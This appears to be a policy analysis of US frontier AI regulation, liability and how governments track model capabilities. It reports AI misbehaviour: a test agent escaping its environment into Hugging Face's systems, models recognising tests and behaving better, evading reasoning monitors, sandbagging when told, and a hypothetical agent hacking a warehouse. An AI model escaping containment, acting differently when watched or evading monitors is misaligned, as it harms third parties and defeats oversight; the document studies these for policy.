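The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill probably wouldn't have covered that break-in, because it applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems offered to other people.

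The idea has some support among senior Republicans. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition includes systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The definition is broad enough that a court might have to decide whether some existing models qualify. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a more modest proposal described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

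Another plan, according to reports, would create an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could pay higher salaries than a government office and change its rules faster. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, while the United States has only about five frontier developers. Each would provide a large share of the watchdog's income, so the watchdog would find it much harder to punish one.

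### Liability for what a model does

Regulation sets out in advance what a company must do, and the government can punish a breach even if nobody is hurt. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and an injured person usually enforces it in court afterwards. The prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand. In most accident cases, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm even if it was careful.

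According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which, taken literally, is strict liability.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent, built on another company's model, to arrange cheap deliveries. The agent can't get low enough prices, so without anyone asking it to, it breaks into the computers of a cold-storage warehouse that has no contract with either company. It disrupts the refrigeration, and $3 million of food spoils.

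To win a negligence case, the warehouse would have to prove that the developer or the supermarket had been careless and that this caused the loss. The developer could blame the supermarket for giving the agent too much freedom, and the supermarket could blame the model. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. Under the SAFE rule, the developer would owe $3 million if the warehouse showed only that the model acted, that nobody intended the action and that it caused the damage. If the final law also required proof of fault, the warehouse would again need evidence from the developer's records.

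If the supermarket had told the agent to break in, the action would be intended and the supermarket should pay instead. The case is harder if the supermarket ignored the developer's warnings and switched off human approval. It makes sense for the warehouse to recover its money quickly from the developer, but the developer should be able to claim a share from the supermarket. Otherwise the supermarket would have little reason to control what its agent can do.

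A hypothetical example shows how the rule could change a developer's decisions. Suppose its agents cause two such accidents a year, each costing $3 million, and monitoring that costs $2 million a year would prevent one of them. A developer that pays for every accident would save $3 million in damages by installing the monitoring, for a net gain of $1 million. If victims can prove negligence only one time in five, the developer would save an average of $600,000 in damages, which is less than the monitoring costs.

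Liability works less well for disasters than for accidents like the one at the warehouse. A developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage imposes an expected loss of $5 billion on other people. But it can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance could reduce that gap, though insurers might refuse to cover the worst cases. Regulation is therefore better suited to preventing disasters.

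The other proposals treat liability differently. OpenAI's blueprint accepts liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but Khan notes that it states this only as a principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard. The July FRONTIER Act creates no new right to sue developers. It also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless somebody proves that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection would help attract assessors to a new and risky business, but the main penalty for careless work would be the possible loss of a licence.

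*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

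In this suit, the nonprofits are asking a judge to prevent future harm, whereas the warehouse would seek money after an accident. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but they don't show which business practice was unfair. The nonprofits are also asking one court to settle a question that Congress has debated for months with far more advice. Even if they lose, the case may bring out internal documents that help legislators.

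### Whether federal law should override state laws

Congress can make a federal rule a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. For example, if the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents were a floor, California would have to shorten its 15-day deadline, but New York could still require a report within 24 hours. If it were a ceiling, no state could require a faster report.

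Obernolte and Trahan first proposed overriding state laws in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Two software industry associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected to the override.

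The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state laws to three subjects: outside audits, incident reports and publishing information about catastrophic risks. But these are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the bill set no end date for the override. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the earlier draft would replace those laws with federal rules.

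The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The White House has made the same argument against state laws. The argument has some force because a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rules for people in other states, who didn't elect its legislators.

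So far, though, the patchwork of state laws has been a small burden. The three laws are very similar, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the strictest of them. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill, said he would prefer a federal approach but that states had "no choice but to step in" while Congress did nothing (Broadband Breakfast, *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

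Safety groups mainly fear that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told senators that, at a minimum, the government should set binding standards, independent audits should be compulsory, and states should remain free to do more. The revised FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and leave states free to do more, but it apparently would not have the government set binding standards.

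Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. Weighing the protections a federal rule adds against the state laws it overrides is a fair test of any such deal, since a rule that Congress never updates could do more damage if it barred stricter state laws than if it only set a minimum.

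All three current major proposals leave stronger state laws standing. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The states helped bring about this protection for their laws. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May that each new state law would raise the minimum that safety campaigners would accept from Congress.

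A federal minimum standard works well for audits and reports, because a developer can meet the strictest deadline everywhere. Authority over emergency shutdowns is harder for state and federal governments to share. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer based there could face conflicting orders if California told it to stop a model that federal officials wanted running for national defence. Congress should probably decide who has final authority over shutdowns, even if it lets states go further on everything else.

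### The case against new regulation

Developers have asked for federal rules, but they don't all want strong ones. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. A developer may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that leave it more freedom, so legislators shouldn't treat Anthropic's draft as the most that a careful company could accept.

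After several AI executives called for slower development in September, President Trump said the claim that AI will destroy the world was a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected more mildly that Congress shouldn't rush, WLRN reports. Trump prefers voluntary commitments and described the administration's AI safety accord as "morally binding".

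Johnson's concern is reasonable, because a poor rule can stay in force for years after the technology has changed. Schiff gave a plausible answer to Trump's question at a conference in October. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he pointed to the industry's collective action problem, much as Anthropic had when it dropped its promise to pause. A company facing this problem can want a rule that binds everyone even though it won't accept the same limits alone.

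## How governments follow advances in capabilities and guardrails

A pre-release test measures one model once, so any regulator would also need monitoring to know how fast models are changing. Monitoring means repeating comparable measurements over months or years to see how fast an ability is growing and whether guardrails are keeping up. Suppose a test in March finds that a model can do a hacking job that takes an expert one hour. If officials also know that the length of the hacking jobs models can do doubles every five months, they can expect a model capable of a four-hour job by the following January, and decide what to repair first.

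Governments get these measurements from their own testers, reports of software flaws and the companies. The measurements all arrive late, and they are weakest for models that a company still uses only internally.

### AISI's trend reports

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the trends, based on tests of more than 30 systems. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% in mid-2025. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI thought models were unlikely to copy themselves this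 way in real conditions.

AISI's most useful figure for planning is a doubling time. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, gives every model the same limited amount of text to work with, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even that trend predicted, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

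The length of task grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, as estimated in November, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months, as estimated in February. A ministry that planned around the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February one.

The direction of the trend is well supported. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate measurements of software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact rate is much less certain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on those.

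AISI's figures also reach the public late. The December report covered models released up to October, and AISI's internal estimate from February was not published until May. That three-month delay is more than half of a 4.7-month doubling period. British officials presumably saw the estimate earlier, but hospitals and foreign governments did not.

AISI has much less evidence about guardrails than about capabilities. In its best-known result, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. This shows that better guardrails are possible, but not how fast guardrails in general are improving, because it compares only two models, on requests about biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, and that basic, widely known techniques still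 worked on some recent models. Governments can therefore estimate when models will be able to do a day-long hacking job, but they have no similar forecast for when guardrails will withstand a week of expert attempts to jailbreak them.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Strong guardrails on the leading closed models give defenders time to repair their systems before other developers catch up and a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Its December report cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models help show how much of that time is left.

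CAISI combines models' results on many tasks to place them on a common scale. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. For a given model, CAISI can then look for the American model with about the same score and check when it was released.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.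 Two models from different companies don't prove that the gap is shrinking, but a government that assumed an eight-month gap in every skill would have underestimated GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 unusually quickly, on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The speed made the assessment less precise, since the two institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the benchmark's most serious outcome, which is running code of the model's choosing on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after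 Mythos Preview first did so.

CAISI measures guardrails too. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks without any openly criminal purpose. A government that tracked only plainly malicious requests would have concluded that Chinese guardrails were improving quickly. Neither test is a good measure of protection against a determined attacker, who can download the weights and remove the refusals.

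These reports have also been one of the few public sources of US government scores for American models, which CAISI uses for comparison. CAISI published the July reports even though the White House had told it to stop, though that instruction may not have covered Chinese models at first. The public series then ended. Public information is also limited in China. The state-backed research academy CAICT tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025 but left most of its reported results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders can learn that some Chinese models are risky but usually not which ones.

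### A yearly survey and a clearinghouse for flaws

Most governments have no institute like AISI. Their main shared source is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit and gathers existing evidence on risks including biological weapons, manipulation and job losses. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

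Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Their survey reduces the first risk by setting out what researchers agree on, but it helps less with the second because it appears about once a year. In the February 2026 edition, they reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later.

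The US government has a more direct source of information in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set it up with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It was already operating when the White House announced it on 14 July 2026, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which repairs should come first.

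Gold Eagle's main purpose is to get flaws repaired, but its reports could also help officials measure model capabilities. If participants suddenly start finding serious flaws in software that experts have checked for years, models have probably improved, and officials learn this from real systems instead of simulated ones. They would need to interpret the number of flaws carefully, since it also rises when more people look. The reports don't include flaws that criminals or foreign spies keep to themselves, and Gold Eagle doesn't cover biology or models that deceive their users.

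It also depends on companies' willingness to report. In GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, experts said its success would depend on whether industry trusted it. A company that reports an unrepaired flaw gives away information an attacker would pay for, and one of the agencies involved, the NSA, breaks into foreign networks. The law firm K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that at the end of July the administration had still not explained how it would keep reports confidential or set priorities. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security expert Alex Stamos objected that Congress had given this kind of work to CISA, which the administration had since weakened.

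Even a clearinghouse that everybody trusted would have little time to act. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after the first attacks exploiting a flaw. Faster reports to Washington help only if software companies also write patches faster and their customers install them.

### Why test results can mislead

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "as the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (quoted in Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Any test can be wrong, but if the error grows with each generation of models, monitoring will also get the trend wrong, even if testers do exactly the same thing every time.

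An error of this kind can occur when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic and outside testers, including AISI, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed in about 13% of cases that it recognised it was being tested, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic checked whether this mattered by suppressing the internal signals linked to suspicion, and the model's bad behaviour sometimes increased. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

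The problem has grown since. In November 2026 METR published a study of 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability, which found that recent models could increasingly tell one kind from the other. The models often noticed that the surroundings looked fake or that the task was a trap. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects that without a change of course later versions will always know when they are being tested. His prediction goes further than OpenAI's evidence, but he is right that similar scores on a behaviour test mean less when the newer model is better at spotting the test.

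An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9%. If the next model behaves the same way in both cases but recognises eight tests in ten, testers will measure 2%. Officials would see measured misbehaviour fall by more than three quarters, although behaviour outside the tests had not improved.

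Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this for now, because by late 2025 AISI had not caught a model deliberately doing badly on one without being told to. AISI did confirm that models can do so when told to, and that it is hard to detect.

A more ordinary problem with ability tests is weak elicitation, or failing to draw out all that a model can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, under the organisers' standard rules. The same model scored 99.9% when a different set-up let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. AISI likewise found that with better supporting software, a model reached the same hacking score using about 13% as much text.

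Testers should keep the set-up fixed to compare this year's models with last year's, but an attacker will use the best set-up available. AISI caps each attempt in its trend series at 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what the models can do. It allows forty times as much in its network simulations. Governments need both kinds of result, but they should not read the capped results as an estimate of the danger. Small changes in the series may mean very little. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, the 41-task benchmark, in its own July report and at 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. Since the weights of a downloaded model don't change, the difference probably came from how the testers ran it.

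Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Mythos Preview 99.5% and GPT-5.5 100%, which are too close to show much about which model is better. ExploitBench separated models well in July, when Kimi K3 scored 32%, but in September OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark's estimates become very imprecise before it fails completely. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but its range ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the limit of its ability. A government can't use a range that wide to distinguish a sudden acceleration from steady growth.

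### What companies choose to tell

Companies see new abilities before anyone else and sometimes report them voluntarily. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps data private on the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government drew on the findings on 2 December when it called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. The companies said that those methods don't share the weaknesses and that the public faced no immediate threat.

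They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, which seems right for a flaw in systems that people still use. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two other cryptographic attacks found with Mythos Preview, because neither affected any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

This was how early warning ought to work, with officials learning of a danger in time to act and the public learning of it without instructions for an attack. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they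 also withheld the dates, so nobody outside can check whether that meant days or weeks.

Companies that inform the government may not do what it asks. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appeared to confirm in their statement that they were continuing, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

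OpenAI's other disclosure, on 22 November, was public from the start. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code. OpenAI reports the loss as a logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the figures can be converted into a typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

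| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model with which OpenAI began to get major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

METR calculated from this record that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). OpenAI attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

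A sevenfold acceleration in this measure doesn't mean that models are becoming useful, or dangerous, seven times faster. The loss doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had taught its models to reason step by step. The slow early period therefore makes the recent one look more dramatic. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss.

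The record is still valuable because a company can measure the loss as soon as pretraining ends, long before release, and a model is unlikely to recognise the measurement as a test of behaviour. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. They would need comparable figures, but companies usually train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and reporting a loss of 0.819. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, though he accepts that legal restrictions following Anthropic's stock market listing may force it to wait until 14 December.

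### Models in internal use

The largest gap in this monitoring is the period when a company is using or testing a model that outsiders have not seen. A dangerous ability can come to light during that period, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing an agent that used two of its models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, with safeguards deliberately switched off. The agent got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

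Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Reuters then reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In late August, OpenAI acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The public therefore first learned what the prototype could do from a victim that had noticed something wrong. The companies that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests said nothing, and a less watchful victim than Hugging Face might have done the same.

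Leaving out internal models can also distort the measured trend. METR's investigation inside Anthropic estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration became clear only after METR added the models Anthropic had not released. A government that relies on pre-release tests sees roughly the same trend as someone who looks only at public models.

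The review under Executive Order 14409 comes too late to fill this gap. Suppose a developer starts using a new model, Curlew, internally on 1 January and offers it for review four months later, and the government immediately decides that Curlew is a covered frontier model.

| Date | What happens | What the government can know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Staff start using Curlew for research and coding | Only what the developer tells it |
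| 15 February | Curlew breaks into another company's network | Only what the developer or the victim reports |
| 1 May | The 30-day review begins | Its first results from its own tests |
| 31 May | Trusted partners get Curlew | Its full results, and what partners report |
| 30 June | The public gets Curlew | What users and outside researchers find |

The government first tests Curlew after 120 days of internal use, 75 days after the break-in. In the meantime, California might receive a summary of the developer's own risk assessment under state law, but it would not get access to the model. Even excellent work by the agencies in May could not influence how the company guarded Curlew in February.

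By May, Curlew may no longer be the developer's best model. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If the company's internal models improve at that rate, its newest model on 1 May can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as Curlew could on 1 January. If Curlew's limit was a ten-hour task, the government would be testing a model with that limit while the company had one that could manage eighteen hours. By the public release on 30 June, the company's newest model could manage about 24 hours.

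A longer review wouldn't help much, because it would still start too late. Extending it from 30 to 60 days would delay access for the partners and the public by a month but still not cover the first four months of internal use. Starting the review on the first day of internal use would cover those months, but it would require many more tests, since developers make far more internal versions than they release.

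Some bills in Congress would let officials see how developers use models internally, but the order already allows a developer to ask whether a model still in development is covered. Curlew's developer could have asked in December.
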